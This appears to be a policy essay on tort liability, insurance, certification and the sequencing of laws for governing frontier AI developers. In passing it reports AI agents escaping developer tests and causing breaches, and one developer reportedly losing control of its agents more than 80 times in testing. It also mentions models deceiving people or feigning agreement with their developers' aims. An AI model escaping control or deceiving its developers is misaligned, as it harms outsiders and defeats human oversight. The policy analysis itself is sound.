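Courts can make an AI developer pay for harm without waiting for a legislature or a new agency. Most claims would fall under tort law, which lets people sue over wrongful harm. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, calls tort liability "America's current default governance mechanism" for developing frontier AI. A government that wants to start with liability therefore mostly has to decide whether to strengthen existing law and how long it can rely on liability alone.

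### From harm to damages

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test and destroys a small firm's customer records, costing the firm $2 million. To win a negligence claim, the firm must prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the loss. It must also show that the law compensates such a loss, which is uncertain because American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial harm.

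The developer would normally ask the judge to dismiss the case. If the judge refused, the two sides would begin discovery, in which each can demand documents and question witnesses. The firm's lawyers would look for messages showing that staff knew the test environment was insecure, and what a repair would have cost. If the case did not settle, a jury could award the $2 million, plus punitive damages if the developer had been reckless.

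Under strict liability, the firm would not have to prove carelessness. Weil, a law professor, gives the examples of rubble from a dynamite blast and a bite from a neighbour's tiger in *Your AI Breaks It?*. The law makes the people responsible pay even if they took reasonable precautions, because such activities are uncommon and remain very risky to others. Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI development the same way. Porcaro (2026) called for the same treatment after the Hugging Face breach, in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*. Using a chatbot is common, but only a few companies train frontier models, so the result might depend on which activity a judge focused on.

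The choice of rule matters most if careful developers still have accidents. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate test if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents will harm outsiders. Under that test, a careful developer would owe nothing and the victim would bear the loss. Since January 2026, California has at least barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

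Strict liability also covers defective products, although the injured person still has to show that the design was defective. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains that well-developed rules apply if a chatbot counts as a product rather than a service. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes a ruling that treated a chatbot as a product for claims about its design, such as a lack of safeguards, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

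### Can the threat of a lawsuit make developers careful?

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares liability with safety rules on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability works well when the owner of a tree cuts it down and it hits a neighbour's garage. The owner knows the tree better than any official, can probably afford the repair, and cannot hide what happened.

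Frontier AI fits these conditions less well. Developers know their own models best, but governments have secret information about weapons and cyber-attacks. Victims of a cyber-attack may never learn that the attacker used AI, let alone which model. Liability has a cost advantage because nobody needs to use the courts until harm occurs, but lawsuits are expensive once they start. Ball cites estimates that victims receive roughly half of the money awarded in tort cases, compared with 85 per cent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

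Liability's greatest weakness is that a developer may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. The table applies the reasoning in Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) to a hypothetical developer with $10 billion in assets. Without precautions, the developer has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident that does $100 billion of harm. Every $100 million spent on safety halves that chance. The developer keeps spending as long as another dollar on safety reduces the damages it expects to pay by at least a dollar.

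| Situation | Expected payment after an accident | Safety spending | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer can pay in full and victims always win | $100 billion | $611 million | 0.14% |
| Developer has $10 billion and victims always win | $10 billion | $279 million | 1.4% |
| Developer has $10 billion and victims win half the time | $5 billion | $179 million | 2.9% |

In this example, limited assets and uncertain lawsuits cut the developer's safety spending by about 70 per cent and make the accident 20 times as likely. The largest real developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so they would have more to lose. But much of that value could vanish after a disaster, before victims collected anything.

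A safety rule can make up for some of this weakness. In Shavell's numerical example, accidents would cost between $10,000 and $100,000, and a regulator that cannot tell risky people from safe ones does best by requiring everyone to spend $86.12 on care. If people have $80,000 in assets and a 90 per cent chance of being sued, the regulator can lower this to $70, because the threat of a lawsuit makes most of them spend more anyway. If they have $60,000 and a 50 per cent chance of being sued, the $86.12 requirement is still best and liability adds nothing.

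Shavell's model has no timeline, so it can be used to find the best combination of liability and rules but not the best order to introduce them. It does show that changing one without the other is risky. Suppose a regulator set a modest standard because developers feared lawsuits. If legislators later shielded developers from those lawsuits, the standard would be too low.

### What lawsuits can bring to light

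Lawsuits can force companies to disclose information quickly. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, fearing that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge ordered the company to hand over his chat logs by 17 April, about a week after she sued. However, the logs went to her lawyers, not to the public or a safety agency.

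During the investigation behind California's November suit against OpenAI, the company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint as reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). That is far more than emerged through the state's incident-reporting law. But the complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that its response to the incidents had been extensive and transparent.

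The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000, though it might count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its agents could matter much more than the penalty.

Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, mainly alleging that it had made unfounded claims about safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the complaints cite the company's admissions about Hugging Face and its unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research. A voluntary promise can therefore become evidence of deception, which, like SB 53's penalties, gives companies a reason to promise less.

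### Making developers pay for disasters that have not happened

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability should remain central to AI policy even after other institutions exist. Weil disagrees with three other researchers who regard it mostly as a "gap-filler" until regulation arrives. But nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupted the developer or killed the people who might have sued.

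Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $100 million, and a 1 in 50 chance of causing a related accident that the developer could pay for. If courts added $5 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the developer would face an expected penalty of $100 million. It would then have as much reason to prevent the catastrophe as if it could be made to pay for the full harm.

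Current American law would rarely allow this. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's own summary, identifies the need to prove negligence and the limits on punitive damages as the main gaps. The Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation, so a $5 billion award would be unlikely for an accident that caused $50 million of harm.

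Another danger is that developers would prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. Weil accepts this, and wants damages to depend heavily on how closely the smaller harm is connected to the larger risk. But a court would then have to estimate both that connection and the chance of catastrophe. Juries can't work out those numbers from the facts of one accident, so this form of liability depends more on good testing than an ordinary negligence claim does.

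By February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026), Weil's framework also included compulsory insurance that would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. The insurance would address the problem in the table above, because an insurer could pay damages that a developer could not. The insurer would also have a reason to check the developer's precautions before selling a policy.

### What courts and insurers need first

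Courts can set a standard of care without waiting for an agency. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for losing barges in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court ruled that a whole industry might be behind on safety. Public expertise made it possible to say what a careful owner would have done, because the government's Weather Bureau was already broadcasting forecasts twice a day.

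AI testing institutes could do something similar for developers. Once a public test has shown that a model can break into a hardened network, its developer can hardly argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. The safety frameworks that developers publish under SB 53 may also help courts decide what a careful company would do, though a company with a weak framework could use it to defend weak precautions.

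Without such evidence, the order in which cases reach court could have a lasting influence. In February 2026, Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) combined lawsuits from across California into one proceeding. The lawsuits, twelve by the National Law Review's count, allege that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions or encouraged suicide. In April, a federal judge refused to pause a separate case about a man who killed his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The first important precedents may therefore concern conversations with vulnerable users, and judges would then have to adapt those precedents to cases about agents that break into computers.

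A case about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University shows how one ruling could affect later cases. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that the company could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. If the court agrees in broad terms, developers will cite the ruling when somebody uses a model for a cyber-attack. A narrower ruling about what the company knew from one user's conversations would affect later cases much less.

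Ball argues that liability would leave the first real standards for frontier AI to judges and juries without expertise, in whatever order the cases arrived. If cases settle, the courts may set no standard at all. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed Megan Garcia to sue Character Technologies over the suicide of her son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided how careful it should have been.

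Insurers have a similar problem because they normally set prices from records of past losses. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them offer policies that exclude AI liabilities, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, has offered insurers optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. One faulty model could also cause losses for thousands of customers at once, which is harder to insure than the same number of unrelated accidents.

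If insurance is compulsory but insurers will not sell enough of it, developers that need it cannot release their systems. Congress avoided that outcome for nuclear power by capping liability before anyone could estimate the risk. Incident reports and test results would give insurers a better basis for setting prices. Insurers can also learn from smaller policies, such as those Munich Re has sold since 2018 to insure the performance of some AI systems, though these are far from covering a catastrophe.

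### New liability laws in Europe and the United States

The European Commission proposed two liability laws in September 2022. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault. If a developer had broken certain duties, including some in the AI Act, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October.

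The other proposal became the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including AI. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the company refuses. They must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

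This second presumption will be less useful at first because the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027. The liability law therefore takes effect before some of the safety rules it was meant to draw on. For about a year, a person injured by such a system will not be able to rely on a violation of those duties to establish a defect, though they can still try to prove it in another way. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it to recover the cost of a breach.

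Two US Senate bills from 2025 would change liability for AI in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people bring federal product liability claims over AI systems. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits over errors by AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, if the developers published information about how the models work and where they fail.

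### Should certified developers be safe from lawsuits?

Ball proposes a broader exchange, in which developers would get legal protection for doing safety work. It is based partly on Hadfield and Clark's idea of licensed private regulators. A government commission would oversee the private bodies, which would write safety standards and audit developers every year. Unlike in Hadfield and Clark's plan, developers could choose whether to join. Developers certified by a private body could not be sued in tort for harm that others caused by misusing their models. The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

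Ball compares AI with other technologies that support much of the economy. If somebody uses a telephone to commit fraud, the victims cannot sue the telephone company. Ball also argues that almost any misuse of a general intelligence is foreseeable in some sense, so the usual legal test of foreseeability would not clearly limit liability. The comparison with telephones is imperfect because an AI model can help write the fraudster's lies, which a telephone company does not do. Liability would give developers a reason to train their models to refuse.

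The protection would not cover harm from a developer's own use of a model. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes during testing and defrauds people, and he thinks the developer should probably be liable in that case. So certification would not have protected OpenAI from claims over the Hugging Face breach.

California's SB 813 would have created a similar system in 2025, with the attorney general licensing the private bodies, but a legislative committee did not advance the bill. In The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, AI policy researcher Anton Leicht argues that such a system depends on the law remaining unpredictable, because developers would join only if they found ordinary liability too risky. Legislators who wanted the private bodies to succeed would then have a reason not to make liability law clearer or fairer. Leicht also fears that governments would stop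 building their own expertise.

The timing of the protection could determine how much it improves safety. A developer that expects misuse claims to cost $50 million a year would spend up to about that much on audits and precautions in exchange for protection from them. Certification would lose most of its value if courts first ruled that developers owed nothing for misuse, but legislators could demand much stricter standards if courts first held developers liable. Offering protection now would attract developers while they are still uncertain about their liability, but it would prevent many of the cases that could show what reasonable care requires.

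Ball includes a safeguard against lax private bodies. If the government revoked a body's licence, every developer it had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits, so developers would have a reason to avoid careless bodies. But if most leading developers had chosen the same body, officials might hesitate to expose them all at once.

Ball also describes a weaker version, in which courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but victims could try to prove otherwise. Fewer developers might join, because they could still face trials. But courts would keep hearing evidence about misuse, and the commission could use their rulings to judge independently whether the private standards were strict enough.

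## Which order should be chosen when time is short?

Several authors have proposed an explicit order for building AI oversight. Nearly all put some form of measurement before detailed rules, and they disagree mainly about how long the rules can be delayed.

### Standards before rules

Ball's plan to protect certified developers from lawsuits depends on someone being able to write good safety standards. In early 2024 he had argued in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that American legislators were doing things in the wrong order. Bills such as SB 1047 would punish developers for bad outcomes before anyone had defined a properly working model. Ball compared AI with cars. If a car's brakes fail and it hits a pedestrian, a court can hold the manufacturer responsible because federal standards specify what brakes must do. In one test, a light vehicle must stop five times from 60 miles an hour,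 slowing by at least 15 feet per second every second. Nobody could yet write a standard like that for an AI model, so Ball feared that the law would treat any misuse of a model as a flaw in it. He wanted research first, then standards, then laws requiring companies to meet them.

The history of car safety supports only part of this order. Congress passed a vehicle safety law in 1966, and federal officials issued the first standards the following year, based on ones that industry and government buyers already used. The technical knowledge came before the law, but the binding standards came after it, because the law gave officials the power to write them. A legislature could also pass an AI law before the standards are written, though the EU's unfinished high-risk standards show that they can be delayed if the technical knowledge is missing.

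*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) proposes a similar order for watermarks, hidden signals that let a detector recognise AI-generated content. Standards bodies would agree on benchmarks within the first year. Regulators could then cite the benchmarks in guidance while companies submitted their systems voluntarily. Enforcement would probably take two to four years to arrange.

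Experiments by Nemecek and colleagues show why they want benchmarks first. California and the EU both ask for watermarks that survive tampering as far as is "technically feasible", but neither gives a number. The researchers made ordinary edits to watermarked samples, such as paraphrasing text or changing the speed of a recording. Detectors recognised 9 of the 10 original text and audio samples but only 1 of the 20 edited versions. For images and video, they recognised all 10 originals and 19 of the 20 edited versions. A larger trial, with 500 watermarked samples for each system, found a similar gap. Companies could call any of these systems robust, and a regulator would have no agreed way to contradict them. The researchers suggest requiring detectors to catch at least 90 per cent of edited samples while wrongly flagging no more than 1 per cent of unmarked ones.

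But the paper identifies only one hard dependency between its steps, which is that a rule cannot refer to a benchmark that does not exist. A legislature could therefore choose the enforcer, set the penalties and make companies open their systems to auditors while others were still working on the benchmarks.

### Evidence before restrictions

The experts who advised Governor Newsom after he vetoed SB 1047 made path dependence one of their main arguments. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out that the internet's designers built it for a small community of people who trusted each other. In 1988 a student released a program meant to count the connected machines, but it spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. The internet still had these weaknesses when it became a commercial network, and by then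 they were much harder to remove.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that opportunities to set policy do not last indefinitely. They favour measures that produce evidence, including developer disclosure, outside testing, whistleblower protection and incident reports. The internet example is a good reason to act early, but it doesn't show that disclosure should come before other measures.

Their account of tobacco fits that claim better. Cigarette companies' own research showed that smoking was harmful, but they kept telling the public that the science was uncertain. The first federal warning, in 1966, said only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Legislators who had seen the companies' research might have demanded more. The weak federal rule then displaced stronger state action, so the delay in getting the evidence had effects that lasted beyond the first law.

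Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, would postpone strict rules for longer, while having governments spend heavily now on staff, testing, secure ways to share information, and reporting duties. They favour this partly because governments predict technology badly. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They also think that regulation is hard to change once a government has committed to it, and that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years. They argue that even a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify the spending.

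Winter and Bullock's plan depends on a legislature that can act once the danger is clear. They point out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They use this figure to argue against blocking state AI laws before a federal replacement exists, but it is also a problem for their own plan. In a shorter statement of the case, Bullock (2026) presents the plan as better than the status quo even for people who want stricter rules. That is true only if building capacity does not use up the political support those rules would need.

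ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that the government be the first to check developers' safety claims, because a market of independent private assessors does not yet exist. The government could gradually hand this work to approved assessors as they appeared, but would always keep the power to step in. Ball's plan relies on private bodies from the start. ARI's order would give officials some experience of assessment before they had to judge private assessors, but it would take longer to produce results if the government could not hire enough people.

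### Rules that wait for a trigger

A legislature can also pass a rule today that takes effect only once a model reaches a certain level of ability. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls such arrangements if-then commitments. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that consumers could not easily get that help from it, and would delay the model if the protection was not ready. Companies can adopt such commitments voluntarily, and regulators could enforce them.

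Transformer, a publication about AI policy, warned that if legislators wait until a model crosses a danger line and then take 24 months to pass a law, the law may come too late. But it argued that writing particular triggers into law was premature, because nobody knew enough about which abilities to look for, how to test for them or what precautions would work. It preferred official guidance. A legislature could instead create the duty and the penalties, and let an agency choose the triggers as testing improves.

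People may also fail to act when a model crosses the line. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a promise somebody might have made in 2020, such as pausing development if AI appeared to deceive people or feign agreement with its developers' aims. The post argues that models have since done such things or come close, yet companies carried on. But no company broke a promise by doing so, because nobody had made this one in 2020. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause unilaterally is stronger evidence that a company may abandon a trigger when keeping it becomes expensive. A legal trigger would be harder to abandon, but somebody would still have to decide that a model had crossed it, under pressure from the developer and its customers.

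### A worked example

In an example with illustrative numbers, a government needs three years to build testing capacity and two years to pass a law. It needs both before it can protect the public, and a dangerous capability arrives in year four.

If the government builds capacity and then starts on the law, it has protection in year five, a year too late, but if it starts both at once, it has protection in year three. This assumes that neither job slows the other, which is reasonable if lawyers do most of the drafting and engineers do most of the testing. The government would still be in time if drafting the law delayed the engineers by less than a year.

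Now suppose that the political opening for a law closes after year two, perhaps because of an election.

| Plan | Protection if the opening lasts | Protection if it closes after year two |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity, then law | Year 5 | None until another opening |
| Law, then capacity | Year 5 | Year 5 |
| Both at once | Year 3 | Year 3 |

Passing the law and building a testing team at the same time is best in either case. The two plans that do one before the other tied earlier, but now passing the law first is much better. A government that leaves the law until later misses the opening to pass it, while engineers can keep building the team after that opening has closed.

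Britain's record looks most like the first row, because the government built its institute first and still had no law to back it three years later. The incidents of summer 2026 created a new opening, so a government that misses one chance may get another, but it may have to wait for something to go wrong.

So far the example has assumed that an early law is as good as a later one. Suppose instead that a law drafted without test results has a 40 per cent chance of being bad, and that waiting for the testers reduces this to 10 per cent. A bad law causes a loss of 60 units, counting the harm it fails to prevent, the wasted compliance work and the effort of amending it. Waiting therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.3 × 60 = 18 units.

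Waiting also leaves the public exposed for longer. Suppose each year of exposure causes 10 units of harm. If the opening lasts, the law comes one year late. If it closes, the next opening produces a law in year nine, which is five years late. If both outcomes are equally likely, waiting causes 30 units of harm on average, so the government should start both at once. With these numbers, waiting is better only if the chance of the opening closing is below 20 per cent.

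Waiting is worthwhile only if the fall in the chance of a bad law, multiplied by the harm a bad law would do, exceeds the harm expected during the extra years without protection. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when the danger is distant, legislators will still be willing to act later, and mistakes in the law would be very hard to correct. If officials could correct the early law easily, so that a bad one did only 20 units of harm, waiting would prevent 6 units of harm but cause 10, even if the opportunity to legislate were certain to last.

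### Can a law be easy to correct?

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Legislators have accepted laws with these clauses as temporary measures, only for the laws to become permanent or last a very long time. Congress has kept renewing the cap on nuclear liability. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set sixteen surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two until they lapsed in 2020.

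Drug review fees have worked better. The FDA's power to collect them expires every five years, and Congress renewed it for the sixth time in 2022. Renewal has become routine, but before each deadline the agency and the companies negotiate new targets for drug review times. Neither side can ignore the deadline, because the fees pay for many of the FDA's reviewers.

Sunset clauses can also remove a protection by accident. A 2015 law shielded companies from lawsuits for sharing information about cyber threats. It lapsed at the end of September 2025 during a dispute over government funding, and Congress took about six weeks to restore it despite its broad support. This risk is greater for duties on AI developers than for benefits to them, because companies will lobby to renew a shield from lawsuits, while opponents of a reporting duty would only have to prevent a vote.

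Scheduled reviews avoid this danger because the law stays in force while officials reconsider it. But officials may not do the review. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air-quality standards every five years, but the agency has repeatedly missed the deadline, and campaign groups have had to sue to get reviews finished. An AI law would need much more frequent reviews, and somebody with the right to enforce the schedule.

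Some parts of a law need updating more often than a legislature can manage. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025, months after the legislature passed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. The final training run of its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the definition, but changing the figure in the bill would have required a new law. For this reason, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends that Parliament leave thresholds and testing methods to a properly funded authority.

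Legislators often leave updating mechanisms out of bills. Earlier versions of SB 1047 had a definition that officials could update more easily, and Winter and Bullock think the fixed cost threshold was probably meant to reassure start-ups that the bill would not cover them. LawAI warned in its *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that these mechanisms tend to be dropped unless somebody champions them. SB 53, too, leaves the final decision on updates to the legislature.

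Nuclear insurance gives some evidence that automatic updating works. Inflation eroded the original fixed cap. Since 1988 the law has required officials to adjust reactor owners' contributions for inflation at least every five years, and those amounts have kept rising. But those officials could use a price index, whereas AI has no agreed index of danger, so an official who changed a threshold would have to make a judgement and defend it.

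Critics of capacity-building fear that officials who are given powers to hold in reserve will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock accept that this could happen and rely on elected politicians to supervise the officials. They also decided not to recommend wider emergency powers, partly because of the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The export letter that took Fable off the market two months later supports their caution, but it also shows that officials can still use old powers when no new ones are created. If a reserve power had written limits, like the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, a developer would at least know how to get its model back on the market.

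Limits on grandfathering keep a new law from leaving out the products that prompted it. The simplest limit is a fixed end date, like the one pilots and aircraft owners faced after the 1926 law. For AI models companies run on their own servers, an exemption might matter little, since developers replace most of them within a year or two. It would matter more for open models, which people can keep using indefinitely, and for any model a developer could keep updating without losing the exemption. EU officials already have trouble deciding when a modified model counts as a new one.

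### Safeguards that are easy to remove

The argument against making safeguards reversible is that their opponents can reverse them too. President Trump, for example, revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI on 20 January 2025. The document he used rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, according to a later White House order, *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. He did not need a vote in Congress or a finding that the AI policy had failed. Three days later he told his advisers to look for actions taken under the old order that conflicted with his new policy, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*.

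Accounts differ on how much damage the revocation did. Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that it immediately halted important safety and transparency requirements. ARI's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next* judged the immediate effect limited. Biden had told the Commerce Department to make developers report on their largest models, but the department did not propose a permanent rule until September 2024 and never finished it. Guidance that agencies had already published remained available. The testing institute also survived, because the department had created it under older powers.

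The reporting rule is still a good example of a safeguard that was too easy to remove. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. They found that no AI company objected to the basic idea during the public consultation, though some asked for changes. Some conservatives objected to its legal basis, a law on defence production, and saw the ease of removing the rule as an advantage. But the government lost the information along with the disputed legal method, and Congress did not provide another way to collect it.

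The rule would have been harder to remove if the department had finished it. The new administration would normally have had to propose a repeal, consult the public and give reasons that could survive a challenge in court. A statute would have been even harder to repeal. The delay of almost eleven months between the order and the proposed rule therefore mattered more than it seemed to at the time.

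Uncertainty about whether a policy will last can also weaken it while it is in force. Nemecek and colleagues argue that companies hesitate to pay for watermarking systems that a change of government may soon make unnecessary. Companies could hesitate to pay for secure test environments or staff who prepare safety reports for the same reason.

A government can make some parts of a policy harder to change than others. A legislature could put the duty to report and the testers' right of access into a statute with no expiry date, and let an agency update the thresholds and tests. To stop the agency from quietly making the law ineffective, the statute could require it to publish its reasons for raising a threshold and limit how high the threshold can go. Even then, a hostile administration could leave the agency with too few staff to read developers' reports.
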